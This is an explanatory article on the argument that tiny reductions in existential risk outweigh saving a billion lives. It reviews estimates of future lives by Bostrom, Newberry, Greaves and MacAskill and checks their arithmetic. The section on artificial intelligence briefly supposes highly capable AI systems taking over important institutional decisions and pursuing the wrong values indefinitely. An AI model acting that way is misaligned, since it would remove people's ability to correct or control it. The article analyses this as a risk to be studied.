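# Astronomical numbers of future lives in the case for reducing existential risk

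## What is the argument from the size of the future?

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, argued in 2003 and again in 2013 that a reduction in the risk of human extinction too small to notice could be worth more than saving a billion people. Humanity might last for hundreds of millions of years or spread to other stars, so far more people could live in the future than are alive today. None of them will exist if humanity dies out this century. If their lives matter as much as the lives of people today, extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, and even a small change in its probability would matter a great deal.

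Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity forgoes for every second that it delays settling nearby galaxies. He argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than advancing technology as fast as possible, even though the estimate seems to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what they could support, whereas extinction wastes all of it. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than 10 million years, since one per cent of a billion years is 10 million. He concluded that utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being that results, should make risk reduction "priority number one, two, three and four".

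Later writers often used his title phrase for the value lost through extinction as well as through delay. The EA Forum is a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources, and its encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* keeps "waste" for delay and suggests "astronomical stakes" for extinction. The entry also gives rough figures for both losses. A decade of delay might lose a billionth of all the value humanity could attain, while a 0.1% risk of catastrophe over the same decade loses a thousandth of it on average.

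The comparison with a billion lives comes from Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He wrote cautiously that "one might consequently argue" that the tiniest reduction in risk outweighs the certain provision of any ordinary good, such as saving a billion lives. In a note to the passage, he warned of unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances. He also proposed that people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He called this a rule of thumb at best, because morality has other ends too.

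### The basic terms

An existential risk, in Bostrom's sense, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An asteroid that kills everyone is an obvious example. A world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow is another, because people would survive but lose the good future that was open to them. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the world recovered.

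In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, considers several definitions of the term and observes that extinction can count only if it is premature, since humanity will die out eventually, at the latest when the universe runs down. She also separates humanity from the biological species. If people evolved into something else, or if artificial minds replaced them, that need not be a catastrophe, provided the successors had the intelligence and capacity for feeling that made humans matter. Bostrom takes a similar view. On his account, a rich civilisation of machines without consciousness would be an existential catastrophe, because nobody would be there to enjoy it.

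Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of 0.01 × £300, or £3. In terms of lives saved, a 1% chance of saving 300 people has the same expected value as saving three people for certain.

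The numbers in this debate are so large that philosophers write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^14 is a 1 followed by 14 zeros, or a hundred trillion. That is roughly four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than the eight billion or so people alive today.

Two views about the value of creating people divide the debate. On the total view, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, so adding a happy life, all else equal, is good in itself. On a person-affecting view, what matters is the welfare of people who already exist or will exist anyway. A couple who decide not to have a child who would have been happy therefore make nothing worse, but a couple who neglect a child they already have do. Greaves and colleagues sum up the person-affecting attitude as caring about "making lives good but not about making good lives".

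### Parfit's three outcomes

The central thought is older than Bostrom's papers. Near the end of a long book on personal identity and ethics, the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare three outcomes. As Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, listed them, they were:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

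Each outcome is worse than the one before it, and Parfit asked which of the two steps is larger. He thought most people would pick the step from peace to the 99% war. The death toll supports that answer. With today's eight billion people, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would add only 80 million more deaths.

Parfit believed that the step from the 99% war to extinction was much greater than the step from peace to the 99% war. He pointed out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history were a single day, everything since the first cities would take up less than a second. Survivors of the 99% war could still have the rest of that day, which extinction would rule out.

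Parfit expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would point to the happiness lost, and he cited Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, for the claim that destroying mankind would be by far the greatest conceivable crime. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness. They care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and would mourn extinction because the highest achievements in these areas still lie ahead. Parfit's own favourite example of future progress was ethics without religion, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960. The second group's reason does not depend on how many people will live, so someone who distrusts every estimate of future population can still accept Parfit's ranking.

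If the surviving 1% never rebuilt, a war that killed 99% of people would be closer to extinction in how bad it was, because it would destroy much of the same future. Bostrom therefore counts an "unrecovered collapse" as an existential catastrophe, though he thinks survivors would probably rebuild eventually.

Parfit also compared outcomes as if each were certain, so he did not address in this passage the value of making extinction slightly less likely. To calculate that value, Bostrom estimated the number of future lives that extinction would prevent and multiplied it by the change in the probability of extinction.

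### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument has five premises:

1. The future could hold very many lives.
2. Those lives count as much as present ones.
3. Creating a good life is as good as saving one.
4. The right way to rank options is by their expected value.
5. Something that people can do now changes the risk of an existential catastrophe.

Together, these premises imply that lowering the risk even slightly can be better than saving a very large number of people today. The more lives the future would hold, the smaller the reduction can be. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney give a stronger version of this conclusion, that the expected far-future benefit of reducing existential risks from technology is vastly greater than any benefit one could plausibly deliver within the next hundred years. They add that a critic might dispute several of the premises leading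 to it.

The claim about numbers looks the safest. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, report 10^14 as a conservative estimate of the expected number of future people, about 10,000 for each person now alive, and they consider exact figures unnecessary. That is fair for the claim that future people outnumber present ones, but the size of the estimate matters more for the comparison with a billion lives. If the expected number of future people is ten times smaller, the cut in risk must be ten times larger to be worth as much. So it matters where the estimates come from, and whether the expected value of the future remains that large after accounting for the later dangers that humanity would also have to survive.

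The claim that future lives count equally means that a life matters just as much whenever it is lived. Greaves and colleagues defend it with a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred. Saving the two seems clearly right, and the later date gives no reason to care less about their pain. Many economists give less weight to later benefits, often for the sound reason that people will be richer by then and an extra pound will matter less to them. The dispute is over discounting well-being itself, purely because it comes later. Bostrom thought that his 2003 conclusion would hold under some discounting of this kind. With a steady population on Earth, however, it would hold only if the discount rate were very low. At a constant 1% a year, the whole future is worth about as much as a hundred years of undiscounted welfare, whether humanity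 lasts a thousand centuries or ten million.

More philosophers resist the idea that creating a good life is as good as saving one. Bostrom assumed it in 2013 without arguing for it, supposing for simplicity that a life's value does not depend on whether the person already exists. Greaves writes that the enormous badness of early extinction follows quite naturally from the total view, but that the implications of a person-affecting view are much less clear. Greaves and colleagues concede that on such a view extinction "would not be so bad". They also mention that some people give bad lives more weight than good ones, and that others expect future lives to be bad on the whole. For people with any of these doubts, the question is how strong the case remains if only people alive today count.

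Rejecting this premise does not by itself refute strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions. Greaves and colleagues argue that someone who sees no loss in people never being born can still care greatly whether the people who do come to exist live well, and can act now to affect that. The editors at PhilPapers, a bibliography of philosophy, also distinguish longtermism from the claim that preventing extinction is especially valuable.

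Ranking options by expected value seems harmless when the chances are moderate. Few people would call a health ministry reckless for preferring a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people to the certainty of saving 100. The method is harder to accept when a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous reward, which led critics to compare the argument from the size of the future to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger gets someone's wallet by promising a gigantic but improbable one. Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term* cites eleven works by people who regard longtermism as false. He reports that critics commonly think rejecting expected value theory, the total view or consequentialism (the theory that only the results of acts make them right or wrong) is enough to refute longtermism, but he does not endorse that view.

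One objection to the last premise, that people can change the risk, is that the effects of most actions fade or become unpredictable within decades, so it may seem hopeless to aim at anything a million years away. Greaves and colleagues answer with the analogy of a golf ball on a windy green. The wind keeps moving the ball, so its position at any moment is little help in predicting where it will be later, but once it drops into a hole, it stays there. Extinction is like such a hole because humanity would almost certainly not evolve a second time. Anyone who makes extinction less likely therefore has a lasting effect without having to foresee anything else about the distant future.

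Their example of a practical step is asteroid defence. They cite a 2007 estimate by Jason Matheny that a $20 billion deflection system could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. This is about the most favourable case for the premise, because astronomers can count asteroids and engineers know roughly how they might deflect one. Bostrom attributed most of this century's risk to speculative scenarios, to which nobody can assign precise probabilities by rigorous statistical methods. Estimates of how much a given sum would reduce those risks are mostly a matter of judgement, and any spending recommendation depends on that judgement.

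### Where artificial intelligence comes in

Artificial intelligence came into the argument as one of those speculative scenarios. The 2003 paper does not single it out as a danger. By 2013 Bostrom was naming machine intelligence, advanced biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) among the likely sources of the largest risks. He complained that researchers might neglect machine superintelligence in favour of lesser risks that are easier to study. A decade later Greaves listed advanced AI alongside nuclear weapons and synthetic biology.

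AI could affect what kind of future there is, as well as whether there is one. Greaves and colleagues argue that AI systems more capable than people could come to make important decisions for governments and other institutions. These systems could keep doing so indefinitely, because their code can be copied from one machine to the next. If they pursued the wrong values, the result might last as long as extinction does. The three philosophers therefore think that even people who hold a person-affecting view have a long-term reason to work on AI.

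Some advocates of AI risk reduction now leave out future generations and argue only from the interests of people alive today. Bostrom (2026) also takes this standpoint in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he asks when launching AI that far exceeds human abilities would be best for existing people and leaves the analysis that includes possible future generations to later work. He recognized in 2003 that this change of standpoint could alter the advice. He wrote then that someone who counts every possible future life should always choose safety over speed, while someone who counts only existing people has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age first.

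## Where do the estimates of future lives come from?

For every estimate, the author multiplies the number of places where people could live by the number of people each place could support and the time it stays usable, then divides by the length of a life. The result is around 10^14 or 10^16 if people live only on Earth, and 10^58 if they spread to all the stars that spacecraft could ever reach and their minds run on computers.

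People often quote these figures side by side, although they measure different things. Some are estimates of how many lives physics permits if a civilisation uses its resources as fully as it can. Others are estimates of how many lives one imagined future would contain, such as a settled Solar System that lasts for 2.5 billion years. Calculating expected value requires the expected number of lives, which is a probability-weighted average over all possible futures, including those in which humanity dies out next century. Most of Bostrom's figures are estimates of what physics permits, and he presented them as potential lives.

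### Earth alone

The most cautious estimate in Bostrom's 2013 paper leaves out space settlement and minds run on computers. Bostrom used Parfit's figure of a billion habitable years and assumed that at least a billion people could live on Earth sustainably. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. The population assumption is modest, since eight times as many people are alive today, but the billion years is a bold assumption because people would have to occupy the planet until the brightening Sun made it uninhabitable.

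In *How many lives does the future hold?*, a report for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, Newberry (2021) set out to estimate the expected number of future lives, which he thought nobody had seriously attempted. He began with how long humanity would last if only natural dangers threatened it. Humans have existed for some 200,000 years, which would be very surprising if natural dangers had a high chance of wiping them out each year. From this, earlier researchers had inferred that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, which implies an expected future of at least 87,000 years. Other benchmarks are longer, since a typical mammal species lasts one to ten million years and mass extinctions happen once every 30 to 100 million years.

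Newberry settled on a million years, or 10,000 centuries. He used the United Nations projection of about 11 billion people in 2100 and assumed the population would stay at that level. Most published estimates of the Earth's carrying capacity, the largest population it could sustain, are above four billion, and a few are hundreds of billions or more. Multiplying 10,000 centuries by 11 billion lives per century gives 1.1 × 10^14, the source of the "100 trillion" that many later writers quote. His shortest benchmark would give 10^13. His mass-extinction benchmark gives 10^16, the same as Bostrom's figure, because it assumes ten times as many people for a tenth of the time.

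These benchmarks ignore the dangers that people create for themselves. Newberry cites estimates that put the chance of human extinction in the next hundred years between 1% and 20%. He replies that a catastrophe can take at most a million years off his estimate, whereas a civilisation that learned to protect itself might add hundreds of millions. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) make the same argument with numbers in *The case for strong longtermism*. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. A 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies it by a hundred, because that future would contain 10^18 lives and 1% of 10^18 is 10^16. This argument depends on the danger eventually falling, because a 50% risk that recurred every century would leave very little of the million years.

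### Biological people among the stars

In 2003 Bostrom based an estimate on the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that it contains 10^13 stars and that an average star could support 10^10 people, which gives 10^23 people. This is the population at one time, not the total number of people who would ever live. If each person lives a hundred years, delaying settlement of the supercluster by a century would also lose 10^23 lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so each second of delay loses about 3 × 10^13 lives, consistent with Bostrom's figure of "over ten trillion". Keeping the supercluster full for a billion years would bring the total to 10^30 lives.

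The 2013 paper moved to the whole reachable universe. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so galaxies beyond a certain distance are already out of reach even for a spacecraft at nearly the speed of light. In a note Bostrom lists the inputs:

- a maximum reachable distance of 4.74 gigaparsecs, or about 15 billion light years
- ordinary matter with an average density of 4.55 × 10^-28 kilograms per cubic metre
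- a "luminosity ratio" of about 100
- one planet per thousand stars that could support a billion people for a billion years

A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 1.3 × 10^79 cubic metres and contains 6 × 10^51 kilograms of ordinary matter, or 3 × 10^21 times the mass of the Sun. If the luminosity ratio means that about 1% of this matter is in stars like the Sun, there are 3 × 10^19 such stars within reach. One in a thousand would have a suitable planet, giving 3 × 10^16 planets. Each supplies 10^18 years of life, for a total of 3 × 10^34 life-years. Bostrom gave this total as 10^34. At a hundred years per life, 3 × 10^34 life-years is about 3 × 10^32 lives. He admitted that the last three inputs were debatable, but thought that errors of a few orders of magnitude would hardly affect a result of that size.

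A year later he gave a figure several hundred times larger in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. The post *How big is the cosmic endowment* on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, reprints the passage. He now assumes that one star in ten, instead of one in a thousand, has a planet that people could live on or make habitable. The number of stars people could reach depends on the speed of their spacecraft. Pablo, an editor of the EA Forum's encyclopedia, gives Bostrom's range as 10^18 to 10^20. Each planet again has a billion people for a billion years, or 10^16 lives, as the Earth does in the 2013 paper. With 10^20 stars there are 10^19 such planets and 10^35 lives. With 10^18 stars there are only 10^33 lives, so the familiar 10^35 requires the fastest spacecraft.

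All these figures are for people living on the surfaces of planets, which makes them much lower than they would be without that restriction. Greaves and MacAskill note that the Milky Way has well over 250 million rocky planets at a suitable distance from their stars. If each one held 10^16 lives, the galaxy would contain about 2.5 × 10^24. Newberry estimates 10^27 lives for the Solar System alone, because he assumes that its inhabitants would live mostly in artificial habitats and use all the Sun's light.

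### Digital minds

The largest estimates depend on the assumption that minds could run on computers. The usual example is a whole-brain emulation, a simulation of a particular brain detailed enough that it would have the same experiences as that brain, if consciousness can exist in a computer. Computers could draw on the entire energy output of a star, and each emulation would need very little of it.

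In 2003, Bostrom used the futurist Robert Bradbury's estimate that a star could power 10^42 computing operations per second, along with a common estimate that a human brain performs about 10^17. One star could then run 10^25 minds at once, and the 10^13 stars of our local supercluster could run 10^38. Bostrom gave 10^38 as the number of potential lives lost for each century of delay in colonizing the supercluster. That is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which he rounded up to 10^29.

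In a 2002 paper, Milan Cirkovic had already estimated a loss of at least 10^46 lives per century for the same supercluster. He started from the rate at which entropy increases, which is roughly the rate at which usable energy goes to waste. Bostrom objected that this number was a poor choice for a minimum because no known technology could turn all of that energy into lives. Bostrom's own estimate was 100 million times lower.

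The 2013 paper applied the same method to 3 × 10^19 stars, which would power computers running 3 × 10^44 minds at once. Bostrom assumed that an average star would last five billion years. Over that time, those minds would live through 1.5 × 10^54 years, which agrees with the paper's figure of 10^54 "subjective life-years". That is about 10^52 lives of a hundred years each.

In brackets after the 10^54, Bostrom gives the equivalent in computing operations as 10^71, which seems to be a mistake. The stars would perform 3 × 10^61 operations per second, and he apparently multiplied this by five billion years without converting the years to seconds, which gives 1.5 × 10^71. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the correct total is about 5 × 10^78. The mistake does not affect the number of lives, because dividing the stars' operations per second by the brain's cancels the seconds.

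*Superintelligence* raised the total to 10^58 lives, mainly by assuming better computers. Bostrom supposed that a civilisation would surround each star with a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors that captures most of the star's light. The computers would run close to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature the limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, and the Sun gives out about 4 × 10^26 joules per second. A star like the Sun could therefore power some 10^47 operations per second, about 100,000 times his earlier figure.

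*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, puts the total at about 10^85 operations. To reach it, each of 10^20 stars would have to power 10^47 operations per second for 10^18 seconds, or about 30 billion years. That is longer than the Sun will shine, but most stars are smaller and burn for longer. At 10^17 operations per second, a hundred-year life takes 3 × 10^26 operations, so 10^85 operations would be enough for 3 × 10^58 lives. This is consistent with the published figure of "at least" 10^58, given its inputs.

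Even this estimate is well below what might be physically possible. In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom cites a bound of 10^121 operations for a civilisation that saved all its matter and energy until the universe had finished cooling. At the same number of operations per life, that would be about 3 × 10^94 lives. He did not use the number, and he described the technology it would require as unimagined.

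*Cosmic endowment*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, estimates 10^54 quality-adjusted life-years (years of life in full health), based on 4 × 10^20 reachable stars that each support 10^25 minds for a billion years. The calculation uses the same 10^42 operations per second for a star as Bostrom did in 2003 and 2013, so the agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right. The entry calls its last steps "extreme handwaving".

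Estimates that count digital minds as lives assume that those minds would be conscious. Greaves and MacAskill argue that leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow a computer to be conscious, and that such beings could plausibly matter as much as humans do. Newberry relies more on surveys in which most machine-learning experts expected AI to match human abilities eventually, often within decades. He concedes that a machine could do everything a person can without being a person in the moral sense, so the surveys support only part of his case.

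It is also uncertain how to count digital minds in human lives. The figure of 10^58 lives is an amount of computing power, converted into human lives at an assumed rate. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Bostrom and Carl Shulman point out that machine minds may not share human limits on lifespan and joy. A commenter on the LessWrong post suspects that a digital society might resemble a swarm, in which individuals no longer held most of the value. It would then be hard to say how many human lives the society was worth.

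The engineering has sceptics as well. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues for thinking harder about what it would take to build a Dyson sphere, in response to forecasts that such technology could arrive within a few years of AI automating AI research. Even a million-year delay would make little difference to Bostrom's totals, which cover billions of years. The totals would shrink drastically if nobody could ever build the spheres, or if other civilisations had taken most of the stars first. Bostrom made his 2014 total conditional on there being no such civilisations. When a commenter raised the possibility of fast-spreading aliens, another suggested dividing by "1000 or something" to account for it.

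### From the Solar System to the galaxy

Newberry based his space scenarios on the energy available. The Sun gives out about two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth, so if the Earth can support 10^10 people, the whole Solar System could support about 2 × 10^19. He assumed this could last anywhere from one million to five billion years, when the Sun will leave the main phase of its life, with every duration equally likely. The average is about 2.5 billion years, or 2.5 × 10^7 centuries. Multiplying the population by the number of centuries gives 5 × 10^26 lives, which he rounds to 10^27.

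In his digital version, each mind uses about 20 watts, roughly as much as a human brain, and the minds together use 1% of the available sunlight. That would support about 10^14 minds on Earth (he uses 12 watts per mind there, which hardly changes the result) and 10^23 around the Sun.

Newberry says he calculates the Milky Way's carrying capacity by multiplying the Solar System's by the number of stars, which he puts at 10^11. That would give 2 × 10^30 people, but he prints 10^25, which is 200,000 times smaller. His figures for digital minds suggest that 10^25 is the mistake. Digital minds outnumber biological people by about 10,000 to one in his figures for the Earth and the Solar System, but by a billion to one in the Milky Way. Replacing 10^25 with 2 × 10^30 brings the Milky Way ratio close to 10,000 to one again. Using the duration of 2.5 trillion years he gives in the text, the corrected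 total for a biological Milky Way is about 5 × 10^40 lives, compared with 10^36 in his table.

Greaves and MacAskill used six of Newberry's scenarios in their own paper, including the one with 10^36 lives. They left out his largest, in which digital minds spread across billions of galaxies and live 10^54 lives. The table below gives the six as printed, along with the earlier estimates.

| Scenario | Inputs | Result | Unit | Source |
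|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virgo Supercluster, entropy method | All wasted entropy put to use | 10^46 | Lives lost per century of delay | Cirkovic, cited by Bostrom, 2003 |
| Virgo Supercluster, biological | 10^13 stars, 10^10 people per star | 10^23 | People alive at one time | Bostrom, 2003 |
| Virgo Supercluster, simulated | 10^13 stars, 10^42 operations per second per star, 10^17 per brain | 10^38 | Lives lost per century of delay | Bostrom, 2003 |
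| Earth | 10^9 people, 10^9 years, 100-year lives | 10^16 | Lives | Bostrom, 2013 |
| Reachable universe, biological | 3 × 10^19 stars, 1 in 1,000 with 10^9 people for 10^9 years | 10^34 | Life-years | Bostrom, 2013 |
| Reachable universe, simulated | 3 × 10^19 stars, computing as in 2003, 5 × 10^9 years | 10^54 (10^52 lives) | Subjective life-years | Bostrom, 2013 |
| Reachable universe, biological | 10^20 stars, 1 in 10 with 10^9 people for 10^9 years | 10^35 | Lives | Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, 2014 |
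| Reachable universe, digital | 10^85 operations, about 10^27 per life | 10^58 | Lives | Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, 2014 |
| Reachable universe, digital | 4 × 10^20 stars, 10^25 minds per star, 10^9 years | 10^54 | Quality-adjusted life-years | Arbital |
| Earth | 10^4 centuries, 10^10 lives per century | 10^14 | Lives | Newberry |
| Earth, digital | 10^4 centuries, 10^14 lives per century | 10^18 | Lives | Newberry |
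| Solar System | 10^8 centuries, 10^19 lives per century | 10^27 | Lives | Newberry |
| Solar System, digital | 10^7 centuries, 10^23 lives per century | 10^30 | Lives | Newberry |
| Milky Way | 10^11 centuries, 10^25 lives per century | 10^36 | Lives | Newberry |
| Milky Way, digital | 10^11 centuries, 10^34 lives per century | 10^45 | Lives | Newberry |

Newberry's estimate of future lives rises by 13 orders of magnitude if people fill the Solar System instead of staying on Earth, and by another nine if they fill the galaxy (about 14 after the correction). Digital minds add four orders of magnitude on Earth, three in the Solar System, where the two durations are rounded differently, and nine in the galaxy (about four after the correction).

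Including digital minds raises Bostrom's estimates much more than Newberry's. It adds 15 orders of magnitude in 2003, about 20 in 2013 and 23 in 2014. This is because Bostrom's biological people live only on planets, about a billion on each, while his computers use the whole energy output of every star. Newberry assumes that biological people can use all the starlight too, so digital minds add less.

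The two assumptions also support each other. Greaves and MacAskill note that computers would survive a voyage between stars more easily than human bodies. So anyone who thinks digital minds are likely has a reason to think settlement of the galaxy is likely too. Newberry treated the assumptions as independent, which he called conservative.

### Why the largest scenario dominates

Calculating an expected number of future lives requires a probability for each scenario. Greaves and MacAskill argue that it would be overconfident to give space settlement or digital minds a probability near zero, since no known law of physics rules them out. They ask how surprised one would be to learn that civilisation had spread across many solar systems, compared with winning the lottery. This is a fair reason not to treat settlement of some kind as being as unlikely as a lottery win. It is weaker support for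 the exact scenarios in the table, where people or machines fill the Solar System or the galaxy to its carrying capacity and stay for billions of years. Estimating a carrying capacity does not mean predicting that anyone would want to fill it.

Their example is a 0.01% chance that biological people settle the Milky Way at carrying capacity. With the printed figure of 10^36 lives, that chance alone adds 10^36 × 10^-4, or 10^32, to the expected number of future lives. The effect is clearest for someone who is almost sure that humanity will never leave the Earth.

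| Scenario | Probability | Lives | Contribution to the expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 98.99% | 10^14 | about 10^14 |
| Solar System | 1% | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Milky Way | 0.01% | 10^36 | 10^32 |

The expected number of future lives is 10^32, and practically all of it comes from the scenario that this person thinks least likely. Doubling the probability of settling the Solar System would barely change the expected number, but making the galactic scenario a thousand times less likely would make it a thousand times smaller. The most likely number is 10^14, so the expected number is a very poor prediction of what will happen. It is meant for comparing options by their expected value, and it is only as reliable as the probability assigned to the largest scenario.

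Greaves and MacAskill write that the expected number of future lives tends to depend on the largest scenario to which one gives "any nonzero credence" (degree of belief). This is slightly too strong, because a scenario with 10^36 lives outweighs the 10^14 on Earth only if its probability is above 10^-22. Larger scenarios dominate the total only if their probabilities fall more slowly than the numbers of lives grow. The Milky Way scenario has 10^22 times as many lives as the Earth scenario, and few people would think it that much less likely. Most people would also find it hard to say whether their probability was 10^-4 or 10^-10, a difference that changes the answer by a factor of a million. Partly for this reason, Greaves and MacAskill used much lower figures of 10^24, 10^18 and 10^14 when they estimated what spending on AI safety could achieve.

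Newberry's main estimate, an expected 10^30 future lives, is hard to reconcile with his scenarios. He asks readers to enter their probabilities into a simple simulation that averages the results. A one-in-a-million chance of his biological Milky Way scenario adds 10^30 expected lives, as does a one-in-10^15 chance of the digital version. An expectation of 10^30 therefore implies almost no chance that anyone will fill the galaxy, although Newberry also argues that it would be overconfident to think humanity will never expand beyond the Solar System. Under his scenarios, even a 1% chance of galactic settlement implies at least 10^34 expected lives.

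Newberry also calculates the expected number of future lives for what he calls an extremely conservative reader. This reader sees no chance of settling the galaxy and a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System, and expects only a trillionth of humanity's resources to support digital minds, which are a billion times more efficient than bodies. Newberry reports 10^28 lives, but his inputs give about 10^23, because a 10^-4 chance of 10^27 lives is 10^23 and the digital minds add only a thousandth of that. His figure is therefore 100,000 times too high, though he describes the report as a working draft likely to contain errors. The corrected figure is still a billion times larger than the 10^14 for Earth alone. But the reader is less conservative than the label suggests, because a 1 in 10,000 chance is generous for a Solar System filled to the limit of the Sun's power for billions of years.

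### The Doomsday Argument

The Doomsday Argument, which Newberry credits to the physicist Brandon Carter, would lower all these expected numbers even if the assumptions about stars and computers are right. It starts from a person's place in the order of births. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If another 10^14 are still to come, everyone alive today is among the first 0.1% of all people, and if 10^30 are to come, among the first 10^-19. Being so early would be a remarkable coincidence, so according to the argument, the total is probably not that much larger than the number already born.

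Newberry replies that this reasoning makes the expected number of people infinite, given infinite time. The argument gives a one-in-ten chance that the final total will be more than ten times the number born so far, a one-in-a-hundred chance that it will be more than a hundred times that number, and so on. Each tenfold larger range of totals is ten times less likely, so it adds the same amount to the expected number as the range before, and there are infinitely many ranges.

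This reply works only if the number of future lives has no upper limit, but each of Newberry's scenarios has one. If the limit is 10^36 lives, there are 25 tenfold steps between the number of people born so far and the maximum. Each step adds about 2 × 10^11 people to the expected total, which comes to roughly six trillion, fewer than Newberry expects on Earth alone. The largest scenario also no longer dominates the total, because a future with ten times as many lives is a tenth as likely.

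Newberry's other replies to the Doomsday Argument are better. Many philosophers reject the argument. Some accept the Self-Indication Assumption, which holds that a person should consider their own existence more likely if more people ever live. This favours large futures exactly as much as the Doomsday Argument counts against them, so the two cancel out. Newberry also points out that the argument gives at most a starting probability, for someone who knows only their place in the order of births. People know other relevant things, such as how long mammal species last and how much power the Sun gives out. But the argument gives large futures such low starting probabilities that this evidence would have to be very strong to restore an expectation of 10^30 lives.

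## How does a minute reduction in risk come to outweigh a billion lives?

Suppose 10^16 people will live if humanity survives. An action that cuts the risk by one percentage point then adds 0.01 × 10^16, or 10^14, to the expected number of future lives. The gain depends on the absolute reduction in risk, so going from 20% to 19% adds as many expected lives as going from 2% to 1%, even though the second cut halves the risk.

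### The calculation for Earth

In 2013 Bostrom estimated the value of reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point. He used his most cautious figure for future lives, the 10^16 that are possible if people never leave Earth. The reduction is 10^-6 × 10^-2 = 10^-8, or one in a hundred million. Multiplying 10^16 by 10^-8 gives 10^8 lives, which Bostrom describes as a hundred times the value of a million lives.

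He mentions an informal poll, mostly of academics who study such risks, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was 19%. The reduction would lower that chance to 18.999999%. No forecaster could detect the change, yet by this calculation it is worth 100 million lives.

That is only a tenth of a billion lives, so matching a billion would take a reduction ten times larger, or one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. With Newberry's lower estimate of 10^14 lives, it would take a thousandth of a percentage point. These are small reductions, but even "the tiniest" one outweighs a billion lives only if the future contains far more lives than could be lived on Earth.

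The calculation also assumes that humanity gets all 10^16 lives once it avoids the catastrophe. Later in the paper, Bostrom notes that a proper estimate has to allow for disasters that strike after humanity has reached an advanced and promising state. He thinks their probability may be very low, because space colonies would protect humanity from any disaster confined to one planet, few dangerous technologies would be left to discover, and superintelligent advisers would help people foresee trouble. The first reason does not apply to the 10^16 figure, which assumes that nobody leaves the Earth. If later dangers stay high, cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 is worth much less than 10^8 lives.

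### The calculation for digital minds

Bostrom then repeated the exercise with 10^52 lives, his figure for a civilisation of simulated minds spread across the reachable universe. He allowed only a 1% chance that the figure was right, and made the reduction in risk far smaller:

1. A 1% chance of 10^52 lives is an expected 10^50 lives.
2. One billionth of one billionth of one percentage point is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2, or 10^-20.
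3. Multiplying 10^50 by 10^-20 gives 10^30 lives.

Bostrom wrote that the reduction in risk is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10^20 lives (10^11 × 10^9). His own inputs give 10^30 lives, which is ten billion times as many.

A reader who noticed the discrepancy posted *Help me understand this expected value calculation* on the EA Forum, having calculated 10^30 lives, and asked what they were missing. One reply confirmed the 10^30. Another suggested that Bostrom might have meant the old British billion, a million million, but then his inputs would give 10^24 lives and his wording would mean 10^26. His estimate of 10^16 lives, from a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, also requires a billion to be 10^9.

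The slip understates the result, and both 10^20 and 10^30 are vastly more than a billion, so his conclusion does not depend on it.

The calculation gives no value to the other 99% of possibilities. This is cautious as long as those futures are good or neutral on balance. If some of them contained enormous suffering, a full calculation would have to subtract it.

### How far the inputs can fall

Suppose Bostrom overestimated the population by a factor of 10^10, and the lower figure, 10^42 lives, has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right, a thousandth of the chance he assumed. The expected number of lives would then be 10^37. Reducing existential risk by 10^-20 would still be worth 10^17 lives, or a hundred million times a billion lives. The table compares this case with the others.

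| Future lives | Chance that the figure is right | Expected lives | Lives gained by a risk reduction of 10^-20 | Risk reduction worth a billion lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 100% | 10^14 | 10^-6 | 10^-5 |
| 10^16 | 100% | 10^16 | 10^-4 | 10^-7 |
| 10^42 | 0.001% | 10^37 | 10^17 | 10^-28 |
| 10^52 | 1% | 10^50 | 10^30 | 10^-41 |

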